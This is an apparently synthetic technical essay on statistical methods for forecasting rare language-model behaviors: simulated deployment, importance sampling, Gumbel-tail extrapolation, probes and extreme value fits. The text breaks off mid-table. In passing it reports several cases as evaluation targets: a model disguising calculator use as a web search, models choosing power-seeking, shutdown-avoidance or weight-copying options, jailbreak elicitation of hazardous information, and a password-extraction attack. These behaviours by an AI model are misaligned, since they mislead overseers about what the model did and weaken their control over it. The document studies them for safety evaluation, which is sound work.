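# Activation Probe Outputs as Continuous Risk Scores for Rare Model Behaviors

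## Why rare behaviors need a continuous score

Rare-event forecasting for language models means estimating, before a model's release, how often it will show a behavior that ordinary tests are too small to catch. Forecasters estimate the behavior rate, which is the probability that a query drawn from a stated distribution produces the behavior. One family of methods replaces the yes-or-no outcome of each test with a risk score, a number for each query or response that should be larger where the behavior is more likely. Forecasters then extrapolate from the scores they saw in testing to the higher scores that a much larger deployment would produce. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs or from its activations, the internal values from which it computes those probabilities.

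### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 3,000 independent queries and sees no failures. If the failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^3000, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 1 in 1,000 serves as a 95% upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the same shortcut, called the "rule of three", to side effects that never appeared in a trial. Even a rate this low can produce many failures in a large deployment. Expected failures equal query volume times failure rate, a relation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses for language models, so a million queries at 1 in 1,000 give about 1,000 failures.

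The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, and a test in which the behavior never appears provides almost no evidence about which. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the average of a small sample is nearly always 0 for events this rare, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes safety tests of different sizes without a single failure. The table gives that chance and the number of prompts at which it drops below 5%.

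| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 60.7% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

These figures assume independent prompts, but real test sets contain families of paraphrases, and a model's results within a family tend to be correlated. With ten prompts per family and a within-family correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur cites divides the sample size by 1.9. The 3,000 clean tests are then equivalent to roughly 1,600 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 500.

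### Counting failures in simulated deployments

The most direct answer is to run many more tests on realistic queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes de-identified conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. A second model grades each reply for a known kind of misbehavior. The fraction of bad replies is the forecast, with no risk score or extrapolation. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

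OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team froze its predictions before looking at the outcomes, simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and production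 environments, which better engineering could reduce.

Rarity limits the method more severely, and OpenAI puts the lowest rate it can measure in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of showing it even once. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) cites this difficulty measuring rare failures as a reason for its own rare-event method. Seeing the failure ten times, on average, would require generating and grading 100 million replies. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

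### Changing the sample

If failures are too rare in ordinary traffic, an evaluator can sample from a different distribution in which they are common and correct for the change afterwards. This is importance sampling. Write p(x) for the probability of query x in the distribution of interest and q(x) for its probability in the distribution that the evaluator samples from. Then

P(event) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(event)]

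where E_q is an average over queries drawn from q, and 1(event) equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each failure counts with the weight p/q, which undoes the oversampling.

Suppose one type of query makes up 1 in 10,000 queries in real traffic, and the model fails on 2% of these queries and on no others. If the evaluator makes this type half of a 1,000-query sample, about 10 failures will appear. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000 = 2 in a million, which is the true rate.

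An ordinary sample of 1,000 would have contained 0.002 failures on average. The identity holds only if q gives some probability to every query that can cause the event under p. In practice the evaluator also needs a good idea of which queries are likely to cause failures, because a type of failure that almost never occurs under q will usually contribute nothing to the estimate. Williams and colleagues propose a skewed sample with this kind of correction for the rare failures that their simulations miss, but they have not tested it.

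The probability of a rare behavior can sometimes be estimated even when finding an example of it is infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

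### Near misses and the shape of the tail

A yes-or-no test discards most of what distinguishes one query from another. Two attempts to extract instructions for making a poison may both end in a refusal, although the first would succeed in one of every 50 samples and the second in one of every 10 billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) calls this rate the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled output to a fixed query shows the behavior. It varies continuously, so 100 failed jailbreaks can each have a different probability of success. If the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the set grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000 queries, a forecaster can extrapolate to 100,000.

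That pattern concerns the tail, or extreme upper end, of the score's distribution. A quantile marks a position in the distribution: a score at the 99th percentile has 1% of queries above it. One query in 100,000 scores above the 99.999th percentile, so that percentile is roughly the highest score that a deployment of 100,000 queries would produce. An exceedance is an observation above the threshold where the forecaster sets the start of the tail. For some behaviors, the exceedance is the event itself. For example, Eshra and colleagues score a reply by its length in tokens and define runaway generation as a length above a set limit. Most harmful behaviors can't be measured directly in this way, so a high score is only a warning that the behavior may occur.

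Tails come in three broad types, and their differences matter more the further one extrapolates. In a roughly exponential tail, each fixed increase in the score divides the number of exceedances by the same factor. In a heavy tail, the score must double for each such reduction, so very large scores remain plausible. A bounded tail has a finite maximum.

Suppose that 1 query in 100 scores above 10 and 1 in 1,000 scores above 20. Three types of tail fit these two measurements equally well but predict different rates of scores above 40. An exponential tail gives 1 in 100,000, a heavy tail gives 1 in 10,000, and a bounded tail that ends at 30 gives none. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions every tail approaches one of these types. The generalized Pareto formula covers all three and distinguishes them by a single number,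 the tail index ξ, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for bounded ones. The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues assumes that a transformed version of the elicitation probability has an exponential tail.

### From activations to output probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the final activation into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes its token more likely to come next. In the small models that Wu and Hilton studied, the activation has 512 entries and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens.

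The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For token i with logit z_i, the probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the sampling temperature, which sets how strongly the model favors the top-ranked token. If one token's logit is 4 higher than another's, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the largest logit.

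At temperature 0, a fixed query always gets the same output, so its elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. If the dangerous token's logit is 0.1 below the top logit on one query and 30 below it on another, both queries have a probability of 0, even though the first came much closer to producing the token. The logits show this difference, which is why someone might want to look inside the model.

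A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on activations from a model's earlier layers to predict a label, such as whether the model's reply is deceptive. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation a by a learned weight, sums the products, and adds a constant b to get the margin w·a + b. A sigmoid function can convert this margin to a number between 0 and 1. Scoring a query takes one pass through the model, without sampling and grading thousands of replies.

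### Two internal signals to keep apart

A probe margin and a model's own logits relate to the behavior differently, so a forecast from one is not necessarily evidence for the other, even though both come from activations.

A probe score is only correlated with the behavior. The probe learned a direction in activation space that separated positive from negative examples in its training data, and nothing in the model's computation makes the behavior occur when the score passes a certain value. A forecaster could know the exact distribution of scores, including the far tail, and still not know how often the behavior occurs. No published study appears to have fitted an extreme-value tail to linear-probe scores and checked the forecast against observed behavior rates.

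Wu and Hilton define activation extrapolation as fitting a distribution to sampled activations or logits and using it to estimate a rare event's probability. Their event is the model outputting a particular token at temperature 0, which happens exactly when that token's logit is the largest. A known matrix maps the final activation to the logits, so the output layer defines the region of activation space where the event occurs, without training labels or learned correlations. Apart from sampling noise, the accuracy of the region's estimated probability depends on whether the fitted distribution has the right shape where there are no samples.

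A forecast of a rare event can be poor even when the event is exactly defined. Wu and Hilton tested several methods of estimating the probability that a model outputs a target token. They allowed each method 65,536 model calls and compared its estimates with true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random samples. One simple method assumes that the gap between the target token's logit and the largest logit is normally distributed, then computes the chance that the gap closes. It barely beat a constant guess. A second method did better by splitting the final activation into two uncorrelated parts and assuming that they are independent, but importance sampling outperformed both.

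Exact calculation also limits which behaviors can be measured. Wu and Hilton concede that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the behaviors people fear involve long stretches of text or actions in the world. They suggest that a broader event could be defined formally by having another model judge the output. Their calculation would not work for such an event without changes, because the event would no longer be a simple region of one final activation. Researchers can train a probe for any behavior they can label, but they must then establish what its scores mean.

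### Where a forecast can fail

The first weak point is how the score ranks queries, since it has to put the dangerous ones near the top. A probe trained on blunt requests for harmful help may give middling scores to disguised requests that are more likely to get that help. The upper tail of the scores would then describe the wrong queries, and a larger sample would not fix this.

Even with a good ranking, the tail fit uses few observations. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation set and acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to which queries the set contains. The set may also be too small to include scores high enough for the assumed tail shape to hold.

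Converting scores to a rate is a separate problem, because a high score doesn't always lead to the behavior. If 1 query in 100,000 exceeds a threshold and 2% of those queries lead to the behavior, they contribute a rate of 1 in 5 million. If 60% do, the contribution is thirty times larger. Forecasters therefore need a calibration curve, which gives the probability of the behavior at each score, including the scores where they have the least data. Queries below the threshold can also add to the total. Activation extrapolation avoids both the ranking and the conversion problem as long as the output layer defines the event exactly.

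Any method of estimating how often a behavior occurs, including direct counting, can fail on new data. Kaur shows that finding no failures on one distribution of queries places no upper bound on the failure rate under another unless some assumption links the two, because the harmful queries may all be ones the test almost never samples. For fairly common behaviors, the added error can be modest. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For rare behaviors, the error can be much larger. If a model fails on a single type of query, and that type goes from one in a million queries in the test distribution to one in a thousand after release, the behavior rate rises a thousandfold while 99.9% of the traffic looks the same as before.

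## Forecasting from output probabilities

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published their forecasting method in February 2025. It needs only a model's output probabilities, which makes it the obvious baseline for any score taken from activations. Unlike a probe's score, its score is a rescaled probability of the behavior, so a forecaster can calculate a rate from the scores without a calibration curve.

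### Three quantities to forecast

Here p is a query's elicitation probability, and Q(n) is the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds. When n is larger than the number of queries in the test set, Q(n) lies beyond the data, so the forecaster has to extrapolate.

Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries of a deployment, and their forecast of it is simply Q(n). The behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose p exceeds a threshold τ. They forecast it by finding the n for which Q(n) = τ and taking 1/n. The aggregate risk is the probability that the behavior appears at least once when the model answers each of the n queries once:

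aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

This last forecast simulates a deployment by drawing n random values of p. If the test had m queries, the top 1/m of the distribution comes from the extrapolated tail and the rest from the test data.

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 queries have p = 0.02 and the rest have p = 0.000001. The worst-query risk is 0.02, and with τ = 0.5 the behavior frequency is zero. The aggregate risk is about 26%, and a third of the expected failures come from the 99,990 queries with the lower probability. The behavior rate, which is the average of p over all queries, is about 3 in a million. Despite their similar names, behavior frequency and behavior rate are different quantities, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other.

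### Fitting a line to ten scores

Elicitation probabilities range over many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1, so a straight line through the raw values would soon leave the possible range. Jones and colleagues therefore transform each p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Both logarithms are natural. As p rises from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to 0, and the second logarithm maps these values onto the whole real line. Any score ψ, however high, converts back into a valid probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

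Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that, for high enough scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. In other words, ψ has an exponential tail. Write Q_ψ(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q_ψ(n)) = 1/n. Taking logarithms gives −log n = a·Q_ψ(n) + b, and therefore

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

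The paper prints this last formula with log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who tested the method independently in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use log n + b.

To find a and b, the forecaster ranks the m test queries by score and estimates that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries score above the i-th highest. The forecaster then fits the line by least squares, regressing the logarithms of the fractions for the ten highest scores on the scores themselves. With 1,000 test queries, these ten fractions range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by another factor of 100, so on a logarithmic scale the extrapolated part is twice as long as the fitted part.

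Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.0001. Between these two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. With a straight line in ψ, −log p falls by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in n.

| Rarity of the query | −log p | p | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 | −2.63 |
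| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 | −1.41 |

The line through the two measured points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Its forecast for the one-in-100,000 query is 0.017, about 170 times the one-in-1,000 value. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 0.996. The line also predicts that about 1 query in 2.6 million would have a p above 0.1, and about 1 in 2.4 billion above 0.5.

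Extreme value theory permits three types of tail, so the exponential type is an extra assumption. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws of model training. A language model's training loss is the average of −log p over the correct tokens, and the logarithm of that loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through n queries for the one with the highest p resembles an optimization with n steps, so log(−log p) for the best query might also fall roughly linearly with log n. The analogy makes this relationship plausible but doesn't prove it, so the method should be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts.

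### Three ways to measure the elicitation probability

The formulas take p as known. For a behavior such as giving harmful instructions, the exact p is a sum over every possible reply that contains them, and nobody can compute that sum. Jones and colleagues use three substitutes for p.

The method that needs the least compute uses the probability of one specific output. For each question, researchers write one short sentence that answers it and multiply the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens, which takes one pass through the model. The result leaves out every other wording, even one that gives the same information in a different order. One query can also score higher than another only because it makes the model more likely to use the chosen wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) identify this handcrafted target as the method's limitation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language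 Model Output Distributions*.

A second measure is the probability of one informative keyword in that sentence, given the query and the words before the keyword. It takes just as little compute and gives much higher values. However, it is computed as if the model had already begun to answer. An attacker can make that happen only where the service lets users write the start of the model's reply. A model that almost always refuses could still have a high keyword probability, because the measurement starts after the point where it would have refused.

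Repeated sampling comes closest to the quantity of interest. The evaluator generates k replies to the same query and takes the fraction that show the behavior. In the experiments, a reply counted if it contained the keyword, so even this measure could miss a correct answer worded differently or count a useless reply that mentioned the word.

The main difficulty with repeated sampling is that low probabilities take many samples to estimate. A query with p = 0.001 produces no hit in 100 samples about 90% of the time, and no hit in 500 samples about 61% of the time. The estimate of p is then 0, for which ψ is minus infinity, so the query can't be plotted. If fewer than ten queries have a hit, the forecaster can't fit the usual ten points. When that happened, Jones and colleagues raised the number of samples per query from 100 to 500. For 10,000 queries, this means generating 5 million replies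 instead of 1 million.

When a query does show a hit, its estimate can be too high. Suppose 1,000 queries all have p = 0.001 and the evaluator samples 100 replies to each. About 905 queries will show no hits, about 90 will show one, and about 5 will show two or more. The ten highest estimates will be 0.01 or more, at least ten times the true value. They will also differ from one another, so a line through them would forecast still higher values in a larger deployment, even though all the queries are equally risky.

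Angell and colleagues show that a small number of samples can miss many queries that sometimes produce harmful replies. They put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. They took one reply per question at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 at temperature 1. An automated judge scored each reply for harmfulness. The share of questions with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but less safe after about 1,000.

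Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by stopping sampling early for queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or by using importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues later did. A probe score, which needs no sampling, would save the most computation where the fixed sentence and the keyword are poor substitutes for the behavior.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned requests for dangerous information about 19 substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the information. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the keyword, then randomly split the rest into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the forecast from each evaluation set with the highest p in its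 deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

As a baseline, the team fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set and used it to compute the highest score they would expect. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −log p as log-normally distributed. Comparison with this baseline shows how much fitting the tail separately improves the forecast.

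The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

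An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a forecast meant to inform a release decision. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method gives no error bars to show which forecasts are likely to be far off.

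The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method's error hardly changed. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude. The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the risk less often, in 34% of cases against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

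The gap between the methods was widest for behavior frequency. Jones and colleagues tested this with keyword probabilities and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, using only evaluation sets in which queries above the threshold were too rare to expect. On a steep tail, a small error in the score produces a large error in the frequency. In the worked example above, a shift of 0.4 in ψ changes the frequency tenfold. When the team averaged the Gumbel-tail forecasts over many random evaluation sets, the error fell from 0.80 to 0.38. About half of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the set, and a developer with only one evaluation set can't average that part out.

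The team tested aggregate risk on up to 500,000 queries, drawn with replacement from the 100,000 available. The test confirmed that a model can be likely to produce the target sentence at least once even when no single query is likely to elicit it.

Most of these results use the two measures of p that take less compute. The team also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with deployments of up to 10,000 queries. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, against 0.47 for reusing the highest p in the evaluation set as the forecast. When p stayed below 0.5 in evaluation but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 three times out of four. These results are encouraging, but the probabilities had to be fairly high for 100 or 500 samples to detect them. The deployment values also came from repeated sampling, so errors in measuring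 p could affect both the forecast and the value used to check it.

For the experiments on misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues replaced hostile queries with ordinary system prompts, the instructions a developer writes to set up an assistant. They generated about 100,000 of these prompts, covering 21 fields such as sales and medicine, and paired them with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option, and computing it takes one forward pass.

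For worst-query risk, the forecasts had an average absolute error in p of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Much of that accuracy came from easy cases in which some system prompt had already raised p above 0.5 during evaluation. In the remaining cases, where a developer would need a forecast, the error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. The advantage over the baseline also largely disappeared when the team scored each system prompt on a set of ten questions instead of one. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

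The team also tested whether the forecasts could guide a decision. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and wants the query with the highest p. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

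### Built-in bias and missing queries

The ten-point fit tends to forecast too high even when the tail is exactly exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum trace most of this bias to the fractions i/(m + 1), which make the highest scores look less rare on a logarithmic scale than they are on average, so the fitted line rises too fast. They calculate that the average forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than that. The bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further. This agrees with Jones and colleagues, who found that fewer than half of the forecasts were underestimates and that overestimates in the budget experiment grew with the length of the forecast. Other choices of fractions can remove the average bias, but the random error remains.

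A test on real user prompts found the opposite error, with forecasts that were too low at some deployment sizes for every model. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast, with no consistent trend as models grew. These are worst-case figures for a single behavior, and they come from evaluation sets of 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest set Jones and colleagues used.

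The size of the evaluation set can even change whether forecasts are too low or too high. In a related test on one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for offensive first words were too low on average from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. Each deployment was ten times the size of its evaluation set. They suspect the scores level off near a maximum that was not apparent in the evaluation sets, but their further checks did not confirm this. Testing the shape of the tail before making a forecast is also difficult. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) documents three ways such tests can produce convincing but false results.

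Forecasts can also fail when the evaluation set lacks the most dangerous kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten examples. The line is then fitted only to the other queries. Schwarzer and Niekum constructed such a case by telling a model to keep a password secret and making 0.32% of the prompts specially optimized attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, and the forecasts were far too low. They point out that no forecaster can predict the scores of rare queries from common queries that carry little information about them. A score from activations has the same limit unless it captures a connection between common and rare queries that output probabilities miss.

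The misuse experiments of Jones and colleagues may have been easier in this respect, because one model, given the same instructions, wrote all the queries for a given substance. Real users' queries vary much more, and even small changes in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 questions. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the worst paraphrase. A test with one wording per question could miss such a jump.

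Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were reliable. This result gives limited support for long-range forecasting, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts paraphrases of the same question in both.

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses, but they do not test the effect of such shifts. Their forecasts also extend over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer forecasts would require generating millions or billions of queries. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion deployment queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million from ten points that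 span a factor of 10 in rarity.

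## How the scale of a score changes its tail

Ten scores are a weak basis for a long extrapolation, and changing the scale of a score adds no observations to its tail. It changes only the tail's shape, which can make a forecast better or worse. Probe margins seem to have a smoother tail than other scores because they can take any value and rarely repeat, whereas sampled elicitation probabilities are often all zero and sigmoid outputs crowd together near 0 and 1.

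### What a better-populated tail can mean

The sigmoid is monotone, so the higher of two margins always gives the higher output. A margin of 3 becomes 0.953 and a margin of 9 becomes 0.9999, which brings the two queries' scores much closer together but keeps their order. If an evaluator scores 10,000 queries without ties, exactly 100 of them are in the top 1%, whether the evaluator ranks them by margin, by sigmoid output or by an unrelated score, though the unrelated score may put a different 100 there. An evaluator who wants more has to draw more queries or draw them in a different way.

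A probe can therefore help only by breaking ties, by ranking dangerous queries higher, or by having a tail that is easier to extrapolate.

Many ties come from the zeros in repeated sampling, and others come from rounding. The sigmoid of any margin above about 17 rounds to exactly 1 at 32-bit precision, and at half precision this happens above about 8. These rounding ties are all at the top of the scale, where a forecaster most needs the ranking. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) documents the same problem in image classifiers whose predictions are ranked by softmax probability. For the more confident of two classifiers, rounding lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 9% on one dataset and 5.5% on another, even at 32-bit precision. Saving the raw margin avoids this loss.

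Better ranking would help more, but a smooth tail is not evidence of better ranking. Random numbers drawn from an exponential distribution would have no ties and a tail that is easy to extrapolate, but they would contain no information about the behavior.

### The generalized Pareto fit

The usual way to extrapolate a tail without choosing its type in advance is to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the formula. Let u be the threshold and x the amount by which a score exceeds it. For a high enough u,

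P(score > u + x, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where ξ is the tail index and σ is a scale that depends on the threshold. When ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes exp(−x/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ.

If a fraction ζ of the test queries score above u, the formula also gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

u + (σ/ξ)·[(nζ)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ·log(nζ) when ξ = 0. Small differences in ξ have large effects on long forecasts. The table assumes that u is the 99th percentile, so that ζ = 0.01.

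| ξ | Score that one query in a million exceeds | Queries scoring above u + 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | u + 6.0σ | none |
| 0 | u + 9.2σ | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | u + 15.1σ | 1 in 102,000 |

Estimating ξ this precisely takes a lot of data. With k exceedances, the maximum-likelihood estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, if ξ is above −1/2 and the formula holds above the threshold. If the true value is 0 and the evaluator has 100 exceedances, a 95% interval extends about 0.2 in each direction, which is wider than the whole range in the table. Belzile and Davison also warn that the estimate can be heavily biased in small samples.

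Lowering the threshold adds exceedances but includes ordinary scores that may not follow the formula, while raising it leaves too few exceedances. There is no agreed way to choose the threshold, and Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures. They advise against always using the same percentage of the data, because a larger sample allows a threshold further into the tail, and they suggest keeping at least about 20 exceedances.

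Schwarzer and Niekum measured the error caused by fitting a straight line to too much of the data. One of their scores was the average negative logarithm of the probability a language model assigned to each token of a reply. As they increased the number of fitted points from 10 to 500, the average overestimate for this score grew about sixfold. They attribute the growth to the tail's curvature, since 500 points cover a wider stretch of the tail.

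The tail index can also depend on how high the threshold is. Let S(x) be the fraction of scores above x and f(x) the density of scores at x. The ratio r(x) = S(x)/f(x) is how far the score must rise above x for S to fall by a factor of about 2.7, if S keeps falling at the same proportional rate as at x. The slope of r at a threshold serves as a local tail index. If r is constant, the tail is exponential. If r grows with x, each further unit of score reduces S by a smaller proportion, and the tail is heavy. If r falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero, the tail is bounded.

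For a normal distribution, the limiting tail index is 0, but the local index is −0.13 at the 99th percentile, −0.06 at the one-in-10,000 level and −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level. A fit at the 99th percentile with ξ = −0.13 would place the maximum at about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, which a true normal distribution exceeds about once in 15 million draws. This error hardly matters for a deployment of 100,000 queries, but it would matter for one of a billion.

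### One set of waves, two tails

Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves ξ unchanged. Most other transformations change it, at least at the thresholds that forecasters can use. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, illustrate this with North Sea waves. Offshore engineers may care about wave height or about drag force, which is proportional to the square of the height. When the team analyzed weekly maximum heights, they estimated ξ as −0.12, which implies that wave height has an upper limit. When they squared the same heights first, they got 0.11, which implies no limit.

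The two analyses also gave different forecasts of the height that waves exceed once in 100 years. The direct analysis gave 14.7 meters, and the analysis of squared heights, converted back to meters, gave 16.3. The gap widens for longer return periods. Wadsworth and colleagues therefore estimate a power transformation along with the tail, so that the forecast includes uncertainty about the scale.

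*Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) points out that, in principle, some scale always makes the extrapolation exact. For a continuous score, one such scale is −log S(x), which has an exactly exponential distribution whatever the shape of the original tail. But calculating it far beyond the data requires knowing S(x) there, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate. In practice, the forecaster has to choose a scale from theory or from the observed part of the tail.

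### How the sigmoid changes an exponential tail

Wadsworth and colleagues calculate how much raising a score to a power changes its local tail index. The derivation below applies the same approach to the sigmoid, which they do not cover.

Suppose that the upper tail of the margin m is exponential with rate λ, so that P(margin > m) = C·exp(−λm) for some constant C. The sigmoid output is s = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and inverting it gives m = log(s/(1 − s)). This inverse is also called the logit of s. Substituting it into the tail formula gives

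P(output > s) = C·((1 − s)/s)^λ

When s is small, 1 − s is close to 1 and the right-hand side is approximately C·s^(−λ). This is a heavy tail with ξ = 1/λ. When s is close to 1, the right-hand side is approximately C·(1 − s)^λ, which is a bounded tail with ξ = −1/λ. The ratio r for the output is s(1 − s)/λ, and its slope gives the local tail index everywhere in between:

ξ(s) = (1 − 2s)/λ

An exponential tail on the margin scale looks heavy on the sigmoid scale at thresholds below 0.5, exponential at 0.5, and bounded above 0.5. If the margin's tail isn't exponential, the output's local index is the margin's local index plus (1 − 2s)·r(m).

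A numerical example shows how far off a forecast on the sigmoid scale can be. Suppose λ = 1 and 1 query in 100 has an output above 0.01. The last column extrapolates from that point with ξ fixed at 1, which matches the shape of the tail there almost exactly.

| Sigmoid output | Margin | Local ξ of the output | True rarity | Heavy-tail forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.98 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
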